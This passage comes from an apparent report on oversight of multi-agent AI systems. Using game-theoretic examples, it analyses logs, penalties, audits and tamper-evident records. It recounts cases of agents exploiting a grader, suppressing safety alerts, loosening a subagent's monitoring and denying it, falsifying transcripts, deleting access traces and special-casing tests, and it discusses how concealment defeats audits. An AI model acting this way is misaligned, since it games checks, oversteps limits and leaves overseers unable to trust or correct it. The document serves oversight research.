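Agents that can choose their partners may need far fewer observations than a public record provides. In *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability* (2026), Leung, Turrini and colleagues trained 30 agents by reinforcement learning to play a prisoner's dilemma. In every round, each agent picks a partner, which cannot refuse, and then both decide whether to cooperate. Each agent remembers only the last action it knows of for each of the others.

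When agents knew only how others had treated them, both sides cooperated in fewer than 20% of games, or somewhat more than 40% if the agent that had been picked also learned from the encounter whom to pick in future. Mutual cooperation rose to over 90% when Leung and colleagues let one randomly chosen agent watch each game. There were 30 games per round, so each agent watched one game on average and learned the latest action of two of the 29 other agents.

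This small amount of information led agents to deal with more partners. Each agent picked an average of 4.26 different partners per training episode with witnesses, compared with 1.5 without them. Without witnesses, agents stayed with partners they already knew, even if those partners' conduct had changed. With witnesses, most agents eventually learned a form of tit-for-tat that copies the partner's last known action, even if that action was toward another agent. Defectors then earned less and gradually learned to cooperate. In a population of 50, mutual cooperation fell to about 85%, but adding a second witness per game brought it back above 90%.

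These agents are much simpler than language models, and they needed about 17,000 training episodes to reach stable cooperation. The game was also easier than the quota game, because a defector gained 1 when its partner lost 3, while exceeding the quota gains 2 for the same harm. The witnesses stored what they saw in their own memory, so no agent had to rely on another's report. A platform could reproduce this by showing the log entry for each transaction to one randomly chosen customer, which would reveal much less about its customers' business than publishing the whole log.

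## From detection to punishment

A breach that a witness sees or a log records has no consequences for the agent until somebody acts on it. Somebody must trace the breach to the agent and the firm that runs it, and somebody with the power to respond must be willing to use it. The penalty must also matter to whoever chose the behaviour. So far the penalty has mostly been that other agents stop cooperating with the offender. An overseer such as the data service can charge for a breach instead.

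### How large a charge has to be

Suppose the service's log has a separate entry for each agent, and the service charges an agent F whenever its entry shows a breach. An agent that keeps to the quota still pays with probability p, because of false alarms, so it expects to lose pF. An agent that exceeds the quota gains g and expects to lose qF. Keeping to the quota is at least as good when qF − pF covers the gain, that is, when

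**(q − p)F ≥ g.**

With g = 2, q = 0.5 and p = 0.1, the charge F must be at least 5. A charge equal to the gain of 2 would be enough only if the log caught every breach and never raised a false alarm.

The discount factor δ does not appear in this condition, so a prompt charge also deters an agent in its last round. A charge can also work when the record is too poor for grim trigger. With q = 0.5 and p = 0.25, grim trigger failed however patient the agents were, but a charge of 8 is enough to deter defection. Grim trigger can take away only the value of future cooperation, whereas the service can set F as high as the agent is able to pay.

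At the smallest charge that works, false alarms cost each honest agent pF = gp/(q − p) per round on average. This equals the loss from false alarms in the best symmetric arrangement between two agents. With q = 0.5 and p = 0.25, the loss is 2 per round, which leaves an honest agent with 1, no more than it would get without any quota. But the service receives the money and could return it through lower prices. If the payer shares in the refund, the service would have to raise F slightly. For example, if ten customers split the receipts equally, a charge of F costs the payer only 0.9F.

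Weaknesses after detection raise the charge too.

| Change to the example with q = 0.5 and p = 0.1 | Smallest F that deters |
|---|---|
| None | 5 |
| The service blames the wrong customer for a fifth of the breaches it detects | 6.7 |
| Staff act on only half of the entries | 10 |
| The charge comes nine rounds late, and δ is 0.9 | 12.9 |
| Nobody acts on the entries | None |

The service may also be unable to collect the full charge. If it can take only a deposit of 4, it has to improve the log until q − p is at least 0.5, for example by raising q to 0.6. A service that keeps the charges earns money from false alarms, so its customers would want someone else to hear appeals.

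### Whose choice the penalty changes

The formula assumes that whoever decides whether to breach counts F as a loss. If a firm tells its agent to fetch data as fast as possible and the agent never sees the bill, no charge, however large, will immediately change what the agent does. The charge can deter breaches only after the firm sees its monthly invoice, when it may rewrite the agent's instructions or cap the number of requests. If the firm tells the agent about the charge and asks it to keep total costs down, the charge can affect the agent's choice in the same round.

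Sometimes a model tends to exceed limits because of how its developer trained it, even though neither the agent's instructions nor the firm's wishes call for it. The firm may be unable to correct this with a prompt. It can switch to another model, but the developer will hardly notice losing one customer among thousands. A penalty would then reach the developer, who can fix the problem, only if many customers left or the developer were liable for the damage.

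Blame is harder to assign when several agents contribute to a breach. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cites a 2025 warning by Hammond and colleagues that groups of agents could develop "dangerous capabilities or goals that cannot be ascribed to any individual". Even simple delegation can defeat a per-account charge, because dividing the requests between two accounts can keep both within their quotas. The service's contract could hold the operator that set the task responsible for every request made on its behalf, provided the requests carry the task's ID.

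### Starting again under a new name

An operator can also abandon the account that attracted the penalty. Let k be the full cost of replacing it, including any fee, the time it takes and any worse treatment that new accounts receive. If a ban, an unpaid charge or a bad reputation would cost the operator more than k, it opens a new account. It therefore never loses more than k, and the condition becomes

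**(q − p) × min(F, k) ≥ g,**

where min(F, k) is the smaller of the two. In the example, k must be at least 5 as well, and raising F above k achieves nothing. If a new account costs 1, the service can deter only breaches that gain 0.4 or less, whatever penalty it announces. The same limit applies to punishment by peers. At δ = 0.9 and with every action visible, grim trigger threatens an agent with a loss worth 18 today. If the other agents would welcome it back under a new name, the threat is worth at most k. A deposit avoids the problem, because the service already holds the money when the breach occurs.

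Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied what happens when players can take a new name whenever they like. Players in their model meet in random pairs for a prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 2 and the other player gets −1. In every period, newcomers replace a fixed share of the players. Everyone can see the whole history of every name, but nobody can tell a newcomer from an old player with a new name.

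If names were permanent, a mild rule would sustain full cooperation as long as no more than half of the players left each period. Players would cooperate with newcomers and with anyone who had followed the rule in the previous period, and defect against anyone who had broken it. This rule fails when players can change names freely, because a player can defect and return as a newcomer. In theory, the players could still cooperate if they all agreed to defect forever after anybody's first defection, since changing names wouldn't avoid that punishment. In practice, a single mistyped move would end cooperation for everyone. Friedman and Resnick also find it hard to believe that no player would bring the system down for fun.

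Newcomers can instead "pay dues" by accepting poor treatment from established players for a while. Suppose established players defect against any player in its first period, and newcomers have to cooperate anyway. A player that defects gains 1, but if it then changes its name and meets an established player, it gets −1 instead of 1. Changing names is then no longer worthwhile unless the player is likely to leave before the poor treatment begins. However, honest newcomers are also treated poorly. If a tenth of the players are new in each period and newcomers cooperate with one another, the average payoff falls from 1 to about 0.91.

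Friedman and Resnick prove that this loss is unavoidable in a large population where players can change names freely. Once a small share of players is malicious or makes mistakes, no equilibrium supports substantially more cooperation than one in which players distrust all newcomers. They describe a support group of about 400 parents of premature babies. After members discovered a hoax, the group had a coordinator verify that members had premature babies, and the suspicion put some newcomers off.

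They consider two ways to avoid dues. The first is an entry fee, which lets members trust newcomers. The money isn't wasted, but the fee keeps out people who would gain little from joining. A fee of 5 would meet the condition for the data service, though a small firm that wanted data for only a round or two would not join. The second is a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier. A certificate provider gives each person only one name for a given community, without revealing who the person is. This can be done with standard encryption. Players who choose such names can cooperate as well as they would under their real ones.

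Since an operator can copy an AI agent at will, the provider would have to issue the identifier to the operator, so that all of the operator's instances share one record. Agents may not put newcomers at a disadvantage on their own, since the language models in CoopEval treated newcomers better than partners that had just cooperated. A platform would probably have to do this itself, for example by giving new accounts a smaller quota.

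### A complaint channel that nobody monitored

In a Google DeepMind study published on 3 September 2026, agents detected cheating but nobody punished it. The Indian Express gives the study's title as *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that the researchers asked 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro to prove 71 mathematical conjectures in a formal language that a program could check. The agents could post on a public board, send one another direct messages and read a shared library, to which the system automatically added every accepted proof. Their instructions forbade cheating and threatened to reject any submission that bypassed the check, but only the automatic grader enforced this.

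In just under an hour, the agents solved 37 of the problems honestly. Then one agent, stuck on a hard problem, found a flaw in the grader that let it pass off unproven conjectures as proved. Over the next 27 minutes the exploit spread, and the agents used it to get the remaining 34 problems marked as solved.

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, reports that nine agents ignored the rule and used the exploit, and five more refused at first but later joined them. Another 24 refused and protested, and 62 had not learned of the exploit when the problems ran out. The protesters examined the library, warned their peers and proposed repairs to the grader. One announced a boycott, and another tested the flaw, declined to use it, posted a public warning and left the simulation. Several filed reports through what they believed was a line to the organisers, but nobody read them until the run was over.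 The agents could not dispute a proof, remove it from the library or sanction the agent that had submitted it.

Detection was therefore good, but the chance that anyone would act on it was zero, as in the last row of the table of charges. The agents could see this. One agent that changed sides had seen its peers' false proofs accepted and concluded that the threat in its instructions "now appears to be a bluff". The scoring added to the temptation because each problem belonged permanently to the first agent with an accepted proof, so an honest agent lost its chance at a problem whenever a cheat's proof was accepted first.

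The same visibility spread the cheating and exposed it. Some agents browsed the library for good techniques, found the false proofs and worked out the trick. Others read the same files and noticed that they contained no real mathematics. According to the Indian Express, DeepMind's researchers argue that depriving agents of legitimate channels only encourages them to set up unmonitored ones, and that developers should provide open channels that people can audit. The Next Web writes that cutting off communication would not have prevented the cheating. It would not have stopped the first agent, which found the flaw by itself, but it would probably have slowed the others, who learned the trick through the library and messages.

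A platform could keep the library open and change what happens after a complaint. For example, any agent could challenge a proof, and the system could suspend credit for it until a second check. Even a person who read the complaints an hour later could have withdrawn the credit. A delayed penalty works as long as the agents expect it during the run.

The researchers also recommend graduated sanctions and rules that the agents help to make, both drawn from Elinor Ostrom's work on how communities manage shared resources. Graduated sanctions start small and grow with repeated offences, which suits a noisy log. With q = 0.5 and p = 0.1, an honest customer of the data service gets about two breach entries in 20 rounds and a constant defector about ten, so the service could respond mildly to the first few and severely to later ones. However, a customer who could easily take a new name could reset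 the count.

The Next Web reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs. The proportions may still differ in other settings, since all the agents used the same model and at least one of them guessed that the problems were meant to test whether agents would cheat.

### When language models punish one another

The swarm's protesters had no power to punish, and they might not have used it well. Researchers usually study punishment with a public goods game. Each player receives some tokens and decides how many to put into a shared pot, which grows in value before the players divide it equally. The group gains from every token contributed, but the contributor gets back less than it put in, so in a single round a selfish player contributes nothing. In one version, players can then pay to reduce one another's earnings.

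People contribute far more when they can punish. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) cites human experiments in which the average contribution in the last of ten rounds was 3.0 tokens out of 20 without punishment and 15.2 with it. Teo ran the same game with groups of four agents based on Qwen 2.5, an open family of language models, in six sizes. Each punishment point took 1 token from the punisher and 3 from the target. At every size, agents contributed less in the last round with punishment than without it, by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens. Part of the contrast with people arises because the agents still contributed 8 to 16 tokens in the last round without punishment, which left less room for improvement.

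Agents of three sizes punished high contributors more than low ones. In the deterrence condition, this makes q − p negative, so a larger penalty gives an agent more reason to contribute less. But misdirected punishment can't be the whole explanation, because the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, mostly punished low contributors and its contributions still fell by half a token. These agents may have adjusted too little for any penalty to matter. In the game without punishment, their contributions stayed flat or rose over ten rounds, while people's declined. The largest model usually kept contributing even when told in the prompt that it was the last round.

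The agents also showed no sign of revenge, which often explains why people punish cooperators. The amount of punishment an agent received was almost unrelated to how much it dealt out in the next round. Renaming the punishment a "fee" or a "deduction" made no consistent difference. Teo warns that which agents were punished varied with model size and wording, and that the program counted unreadable answers as zero punishment. The models are small and old by the standards of 2026, so the result is weak evidence about the agents that firms now deploy.

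Punishment can also raise contributions while lowering everyone's payoffs. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, had four larger models play ten rounds that allowed punishment, with or without a channel for one-word messages.

| Growth of the pot | Messages | Share of tokens contributed | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | No | 48% | 184.4 |
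| 1.6 times | Yes | 71% | 127.5 |
| 4 times | No | 55% | 457.9 |
| 4 times | Yes | 100% | 480.0 |

At the lower multiplier, messages raised contributions by about half, but payoffs fell by 31%. Madmoun and Lahlou explain that agents signalling their willingness to cooperate became targets for exploitation and punishment. Exploitation alone can't account for the fall, because it only moves tokens between agents, and each extra token contributed was worth 1.6 tokens to the group. The missing tokens must have been lost to punishment, which destroys 4 tokens for every one the punisher spends. In a related part of the study, one agent considered it worthwhile to punish a player for contributing 10 tokens when others had contributed 12 to 15.

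At the higher multiplier, everyone contributed and payoffs rose. Punishment is less necessary when cooperation is so valuable. If the multiplier was below 4, each agent still earned slightly more by keeping a token than by contributing it. At exactly 4, a contributor among four players gets its whole token back, so it has no incentive to defect. These results therefore do not show that messages and punishment work well in a high-stakes dilemma. Madmoun and Lahlou report no margins of error for the comparison.

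### Giving one agent the power to punish

Groups can avoid some of these problems by leaving punishment to a manager. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun et al., 2026) tested this with six language models in a five-agent public goods game. Each agent received 20 tokens per round, and the pot grew by a factor of 1.6. The manager could see every contribution, while the workers saw only the total. The manager could spend up to 10 tokens per round on punishment, and each token removed 3 from the target. A separate budget paid for rewards.

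The manager could punish a single worker enough to deter it from defecting. A worker that contributed all 20 tokens got 6.4 of them back, so it could gain 13.6 by contributing nothing. The manager could spend 5 tokens to remove 15 from that worker, more than it gained. Its whole budget could remove 30 tokens, enough to punish two complete free riders this heavily but not three. If all four workers contributed nothing, the manager could remove only 7.5 from each, and each would still gain by defecting.

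The manager must also have an incentive to punish, since the tokens it spends come out of its own earnings. If spending 5 tokens leads a worker to contribute everything in the next round, the manager's share of that contribution is 6.4 tokens, more than it spent. The manager has no such incentive in the last round.

Seyedin and colleagues counted a contribution of any size as cooperation. They report that Grok 3 cooperated in 16% of cases without a manager and in 100% with one. Qwen Plus went from 0% to between 56% and 76%, depending on how the group chose its manager, but continued to break promises. This comparison overstates the effect of enforcement, because only the groups with a manager could also talk. In a separate experiment without a manager, talk alone raised Grok's cooperation from 4.5% to 95% and brought Qwen's to 62%.

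Mixed groups provide a fairer test because their members could talk with or without an elected manager. Each group combined five of the six models. With a manager, 99–100% of decisions were cooperative. Without one, the rate dropped by 9 to 19.5 percentage points in every group that included Qwen, but by only half a point in the group that did not. When Qwen and Grok were both present, their contributions fell towards zero by round 20. However, four Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents kept cooperation at 99.5% alongside a single Qwen agent without a manager. The manager seems to have mattered most in groups with more than one likely defector.

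Enforcement also gave the agents a new prize to compete for, the manager's job. When the manager was unpaid, only Claude and Qwen privately offered deals for votes. When the job paid 5 tokens per round, three more models did the same, and only GPT-4o did not. Elections rarely removed a manager. Groups that used a single model never replaced theirs in 27 elections, and mixed groups did so in 4 out of 48. A platform that relies on an agent to punish others therefore needs someone outside the group who can review and replace that agent.

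In another experiment, Seyedin and colleagues varied who could see the punishments, while the manager still saw every contribution. They counted a promise as broken if an agent's contribution differed substantially from what it had announced.

| Model | Promises broken when everyone saw each punishment and the reason | Promises broken when targets saw only their own loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 2.0% |
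| GPT-4o | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| Grok 3 | 0.0% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.2% | 7.3% |
| Qwen Plus | 21.4% | 21.7% |

Four models broke more promises when punishment was less visible. An agent that sees others lose tokens for breaking promises learns that the manager acts on what it sees, just as the agents in DeepMind's swarm learned that nobody acted on what they saw. But the differences are small. Seyedin and colleagues ran five trials per condition, give no measure of variation, and advise caution about gaps of a few points.

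### Seeing teammates break a rule

An agent may follow its peers even when there is no prize to compete for. In *AI agents fall for peer group pressure*, Viljami Laurmaa, an engineer at the security company Check Point, describes a test of this in which the company placed an agent in a simulated finance team and forbade it to open a certain folder. The agent needed a file from that folder for its report, so it could obey only by saying that it was blocked and asking for help. Before each step, it read a board of messages that the experimenters had written in advance and attributed to ten teammates.

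The agent broke the rule less often when teammates argued for opening the folder. It did so in 33% of runs without such arguments, 11% when teammates insisted that the restriction no longer applied, 9% when they argued that the benefits outweighed the drawbacks, and 17% when one of them asked for a favour in return for earlier help. The agent broke the rule more often when it saw teammates change their minds. In the main series, some teammates first agreed to respect the rule and later reported that they had opened the folder. The agent opened it in 44% of runs when no teammate reversed, 74% when four did, and 98% when eight did.

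In more than 400 violations that followed such reversals, the agent never mentioned a teammate as a reason, and about 90% of the time it gave no explanation. An investigator who read only that agent's log would see an isolated breach. To find the teammate's influence, the investigator would need to know which messages the agent had read before it acted, and in what order.

Check Point sells software that controls what agents can do, so it has a commercial interest in such findings. Laurmaa does not name the model, and the experimenters tuned the scenario so that the agent would start out undecided, which makes any influence look larger than it would for an agent with a firm tendency either way. The percentages are therefore not estimates of how often agents in real firms would follow their peers. In DeepMind's swarm, where the peers were real agents and some objected openly, 24 of the 38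 agents that knew about the exploit refused to use it.

The finance test also does not show why the reversals had such an effect. The agent may have imitated its teammates, or it may have inferred from their reports that opening the folder had no consequences. An experimenter could separate these explanations by adding a condition in which the teammates report that they opened the folder and then lost their access. If the agent still followed them, a visible penalty would not be enough to deter it, and the firm would have to block access to the folder.

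## Actions that leave no reliable record

A log can miss an agent's actions if it doesn't cover every way of taking them, just as a block on a folder can fail if it doesn't cover every way of opening the folder. An agent that wants more data than its quota allows may find a way to get it that the log doesn't record, and a penalty for recorded breaches gives it a reason to look for one.

### Four gaps in a record

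| Gap | Example at the data service | Evidence that may remain |
|---|---|---|
| The system never logs the action | A tool still in testing returns rows without counting requests | Slower service for everyone; the log of the firm whose agent sent the requests |
| The agent acts outside the approved interface | It takes the rows from a partner firm's copy of the database | The partner's log |
| Someone alters the entry afterwards | The usage log now shows 100 requests instead of 150 | Copies of the log kept elsewhere |
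| Nobody reads the entry | The log shows 150 requests, but no one opens it | The entry itself |

Altered entries do the most widespread damage, because once an agent can edit the log, every clean entry is weaker evidence of good conduct. A log that only omits some actions is still accurate about the others. An agent with edit access could also add false breaches to a rival's record, so editing could raise the false-alarm probability p as well as lower the detection probability q.

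Log entries that nobody has read are an easier problem to fix, because the evidence still exists and reading it late has the same effect as recording it late. But the delay can be long. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer*, an OpenAI agent reached non-public files on an Australian government portal on 18 June 2026, and Services Australia, the agency concerned, heard about it on 10 September, 84 days later.

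*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that agents produce intermediate actions and outputs faster than their users can meaningfully review them. A program can flag suspicious entries, but people still have to check them. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) concludes that a partial investment in AI monitoring can therefore congest human review instead of deterring violations, and that the false-positive rate matters as much as the intensity of detection when human reviewers are scarce.

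Suppose customers send the service 10,000 requests a day, 20 of which are breaches, and staff can check 50 flagged requests a day, chosen at random. A program that flags 90% of breaches and 1% of other requests produces about 118 flags. Staff check 42% of them, so q is about 0.38. A more sensitive program that flags 99% of breaches and 5% of other requests produces about 519 flags. Staff then check less than 10% of them, and q drops below 0.10.

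Even a careful reader of the logs can miss a breach that several agents commit together. Reid and colleagues note that planning and deliberation may be spread across many agents and hand-overs, so that no single log contains the full chain of reasoning, even if each one is legible.

### Gaps that an agent can choose

In the test for claims on the fast slot, random gaps only slowed detection, while gaps chosen by the agent could prevent it. The same difference affects deterrence. Suppose an agent can breach the quota by several routes, and the record never raises a false alarm. Let gᵣ be what a breach by route r gains and qᵣ the chance that others find out about it. The earlier condition for grim trigger must then hold for each route separately:

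**δ ≥ gᵣ/(gᵣ + qᵣℓ) for every route r.**

An agent will defect if even one way of defecting benefits it, so cooperation is stable only when the highest threshold among those ways is met. When g and ℓ both equal 2, that threshold is 1/(1 + q).

| How the agent can breach | Detection probability q | Lowest δ that deters it |
|---|---|---|
| Through the logged tool | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| Through the logged tool, when the log loses half of its entries at random | 0.475 | 0.68 |
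| By an unlogged route that others notice only through its effects | 0.2 | 0.83 |

At δ = 0.7, the agents can cooperate when the log loses half of its entries, but not when it is complete except for one route, because a defector will take that route. An average detection probability over all requests would hide this problem, because it mostly reflects the routes honest agents use. If 99% of ordinary requests go through the logged tool, the average is about 0.94, and δ = 0.7 would be more than enough if defectors used the same routes as honest agents.

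The service can restore cooperation without logging the last route. At δ = 0.7, the threat of losing future cooperation can deter a gain of at most qℓδ/(1 − δ), which for the unlogged route is about 0.93. An agent gains 2 from a breach, so breaching is no longer worthwhile if each use of the route lowers the agent's payoff by about 1.07. The service could do this by slowing the connection or adding an approval step, which is a good remedy if honest agents don't need the route. Alternatively, the threat alone would be enough if the service noticed 43% of unlogged breaches through their effects, instead of 20%.

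Assuming no false alarms makes breaches through the unlogged route look easier to deter than they are, since a slow day can have many causes. With q = 0.2 and p = 0.1, a warning is only twice as likely after a breach as without one, and grim trigger fails at any δ. Unlogged breaches are also harder for an overseer to deter with charges. With no false alarms, a charge of 2.1 deters breaches through the logged tool, but the unlogged route requires 10.

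All this assumes that the agent knows which route is unlogged. If it had to guess between two routes with detection probabilities of 0.95 and 0.2, its average chance of being caught would be 0.575, and a δ of 0.64 would be enough to sustain cooperation. But it may not have to guess for long, because an operator that runs thousands of instances can learn which breaches go unpunished. General-purpose tools also make actions harder to observe, because a single logged command can contain many actions that nobody sees separately.

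### When audits lead to concealment

An agent can also spend effort to make a breach harder to prove. The economists Joshua Gans and Richard Holden modelled this choice in a 2026 working paper, which Market Business News summarises. In their model, a provider sets an agent's objective and decides when to inspect its work. The agent can stay on the authorised path or leave it, and if it leaves, it can spend effort to hide what it did. More frequent audits deter some agents from breaking the rules but give those that still break them a stronger reason to hide the breach.

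A simplified version with the quota game's numbers shows both effects. Suppose an agent gains 2 from a breach, and the service audits a random share of rounds and charges 20 for each breach it can prove. An audit always finds proof of an open breach, but an agent can pay 0.5 to conceal a breach, which cuts the chance that an audit finds proof to one in ten.

| Chance of an audit | Expected cost of an open breach | Expected cost of a concealed breach | What the agent does | Breaches caught per 100 rounds |
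|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.40 | 0.54 | Breaches openly | 2 |
| 6% | 1.20 | 0.62 | Breaches and conceals it | 0.6 |
| 75% | 15 | 2 | Keeps to the quota | 0 |

When the audit rate rises from 2% to 6%, the service catches 70% fewer breaches, although the agent breaches as often as before. If the service's operators look only at the number caught, they could think that the audits are working. To find out, they need a measure that doesn't depend on evidence agents can hide, such as the total load on the database. They could also stage concealed breaches and count how many the auditors find.

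In Gans and Holden's model, rare audits can still deter every type of agent if evidence of a breach survives attempts to conceal it, the agent doesn't learn before acting whether an audit is coming, and the provider can make the penalty large enough. In the example, auditing 2% of rounds would suffice if the penalty were 750, since a concealed breach would then cost the agent 2 on average. But if concealment removed all proof, a breach would cost the agent at most 0.5, however large the penalty. The provider would then have to make breaches less profitable or concealment more expensive. Gans and Holden also discuss giving credit to an agent that stops or discloses a problem.

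The penalty in their model is part of the agent's objective, so no one has to collect it. But it will deter an agent only if training has made the agent pursue that objective. The model is theoretical, and they have not tested it on deployed agents.

*Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* presents an economic model in which the person in charge hides from an AI system whether its task is real or part of a test. A system with the wrong aims may then reveal them during a test, or behave well during a real task in case it is a test.

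### Agents that expected someone to check

An incident at OpenAI shows how agents may respond when they expect a check. In July 2026, agents that the company was testing on hacking tasks attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Two people from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' actions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, meant to be isolated from one another, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

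Many of these agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible to complete in the required way. They looked for ways to cheat, but believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject an improper solution. OpenAI had not set up such a check. At least a fifth of the agents whose transcripts METR examined showed clear interest in tampering with the transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained some falsified entries.

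Gans and Holden's model predicts that agents will act this way if an expected audit doesn't deter them. But every agent faced the same test, so the incident cannot show how many would have falsified entries if they had not expected a check. The falsified experiments METR found were all small and easy to spot. The investigators looked for subtler falsifications and found none, though they could not rule them out.

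The transcripts also contained the agents' reasoning, which the agents showed little sign of trying to falsify. They explained their tampering there, and in the cases METR saw, they were always trying to fool the automated scorer, not people. Agents may stop being this open if developers punish them for what they write. Reid and colleagues warn that monitoring agents' reasoning and messages can pressure them to communicate in secret codes.

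Other parts of the record were missing. Most transcripts lacked a small amount of the agent's activity, and some messages had passed through other services. METR estimates that it had a bit over 90% of what the agents did on the board during the period it studied. The remaining record was also difficult to read, because there were about 1,300 transcripts and many were millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long. The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading.

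In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents weakened monitoring during ordinary engineering work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* describes both. In one, a researcher had told an agent not to post messages while it searched a chat channel. The agent eventually applied this rule to automatic safety alerts and had them suppressed. The monitor kept recording its findings, but no person received an alert. In the other case, an agent gave a subagent a task and loosened the monitoring requirement in the subagent's instructions. Both agents then treated the looser wording as permission to remove the monitor. When the user asked the agent that had delegated the task whether it had removed the monitor, it denied doing so.

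OpenAI also found several cases in which an agent, while still monitored itself, launched new software with monitoring turned off.

Neither agent obviously gained from what it did, which makes these cases harder to explain with a model of costs and benefits. OpenAI says it has no satisfying explanation yet. It plans tests to distinguish a model that doesn't understand why monitoring matters from one that tends to evade it. Better instructions might be enough to correct a misunderstanding, but a model that tends to evade monitoring would need controls it cannot switch off. The changes OpenAI has made or plans would help in either case. An automatic reviewer now has instructions to block attempts to disable monitoring, and the company plans to shut down any workload that cannot show it is adequately monitored.

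Outsiders may not be able to tell deliberate concealment from an accident. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI agents hid hacking traces on government sites* reports that the forensics firm Asymmetric Security examined how OpenAI agents collected data from 55 websites. The firm found that the agents had deleted records of their access or made them inaccessible. It could not establish whether the agents meant to hide their activity or were working around a test's restrictions.

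Agents that expect scrutiny do not always hide their actions. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) gave coding agents tasks whose tests no correct program could pass, so any agent that passed had cheated. Each time an agent cheated, it added a special case to the program to satisfy a faulty test. Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 22 of 60 such tasks, and Ghosh then added one sentence to its instructions.

| Content of the added sentence | Tasks on which Sonnet cheated, out of 60 |
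|---|---|
| No added sentence | 22 |
| An AI reviewer will read the full transcript | 8 |
| A person will review the work | 6 |
| The session is recorded | 6 |
| Do not write special cases for the tests | 1 |

The notices did not reduce the number of ordinary tasks that the model solved honestly. In another test, Ghosh gave the model a second command line and falsely described it as unrecorded. None of the four remaining cases of cheating used it. Four cases are too few to show that models ignore a supposedly unrecorded command line, since even if half of all cheating took place there, there would be a one in sixteen chance that none of the four cases did.

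The sentence with the largest effect didn't mention monitoring, so the others may have worked partly by reminding the model what its users wanted, not only by making detection seem more likely. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports that telling agents someone would monitor their behaviour or their thoughts generally made collusion less severe, but only marginally.

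### Records outside the agent's reach

Telling an agent that its actions will be recorded means little if the agent can rewrite the record. In Ghosh's experiments, each agent worked in a closed environment with no network connection. A program on the host machine, outside that environment, recorded and signed every tool call. The host also ran hidden tests on a copy of the agent's files, taken after the agent had stopped.

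Tamper-evident logs protect old entries in a similar way. Each entry can include a hash, or fingerprint, of the one before it. Changing an old entry changes its fingerprint, so a forger has to rewrite every later entry to make them match. Those entries' fingerprints then change too, so anyone who has kept a recent one can detect the forgery. The log doesn't have to be public. The data service could send its customers one fingerprint a day without revealing anyone's requests.

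Ghosh demonstrated the difference with a scripted attack. The script rewrote a transcript stored where the agent could change it, and a simple keyword search of the transcript then missed two calls that the signed log still contained. In 40 further runs, Sonnet never touched its own transcript, so the demonstration shows that an agent could hide calls this way, but not that Sonnet tends to.

A signature or fingerprint shows only that nobody has changed an entry since the logging program wrote it. If an agent gives that program a false account, the log will preserve it unchanged. Outsiders must also trust whoever holds the signing key, as Ghosh acknowledges about his own system.

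Even a complete log needs interpretation. In Ghosh's main study, fixed rules applied to the host's record found only 27 of 55 cheats, because many of the special cases looked like ordinary code. A language model acting as judge found all 55, and both methods flagged five of 202 honest runs. Ghosh concludes that the protected record should serve as evidence for a judge, not replace the judge.

### Matching two parties' records

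Customers who don't trust a firm's log can compare it with one the firm doesn't control, such as a data service's log. If each log misses 20% of breaches, independently of the other, only 4% of breaches will be missing from both. To hide a breach, an agent must alter both logs or find a route that appears in neither.

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) works through an example of an agent that checks a company's purchases by matching orders, invoices and delivery receipts. When the agent reports on its own exceptions, the audit gets the lowest possible grade for independence because the agent is reviewing itself. With a separate auditor and protected records, the audit always detects a duplicate invoice with altered payment details, and rewriting the exception log breaks a mathematical proof of its integrity. These conclusions follow from the design of the example,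 which nobody has tested in a real company.

METR used the same principle to estimate how much of the OpenAI incident its data covered. The investigators picked 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Starting from the messages reveals which agents are missing from the transcripts but not conversations that took place elsewhere, so the investigators also had to search the transcripts for signs of other channels.

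A mismatch alone doesn't prove a breach, since broken connections and differing clocks can make two honestly kept logs differ. Matching also depends on the two parties having opposed interests. A customer that exceeds its quota and a service that charges by the request may both prefer to leave out the extra requests, and their logs will then match.

### Watching outcomes

When an action leaves no record, an overseer can look at its effects. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) illustrates this with a gold mine whose owner can't see whether a miner works hard. The miner finds $2,000 of gold with probability 2/3 if he works hard and 1/3 if he doesn't, and otherwise finds $500 of gold. A fixed wage gives him no reason to work hard, so the owner pays nothing and expects a profit of $1,000. If the owner instead pays $100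 only after a $2,000 find, hard work becomes worthwhile for the miner, and the owner's expected profit rises to about $1,433.

The bonus still goes to a lazy miner who is lucky and not to a hard-working one who is unlucky, so judging by outcomes can also produce false alarms. Outcomes are most useful when they are hard to fake and unlikely to have an innocent explanation. Infosecurity Magazine reports that during an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system and contained the incident within an hour. The data service could likewise compare the rows leaving its database with the rows in its request log. A discrepancy would reveal an unlogged route even if no one knew where it was.

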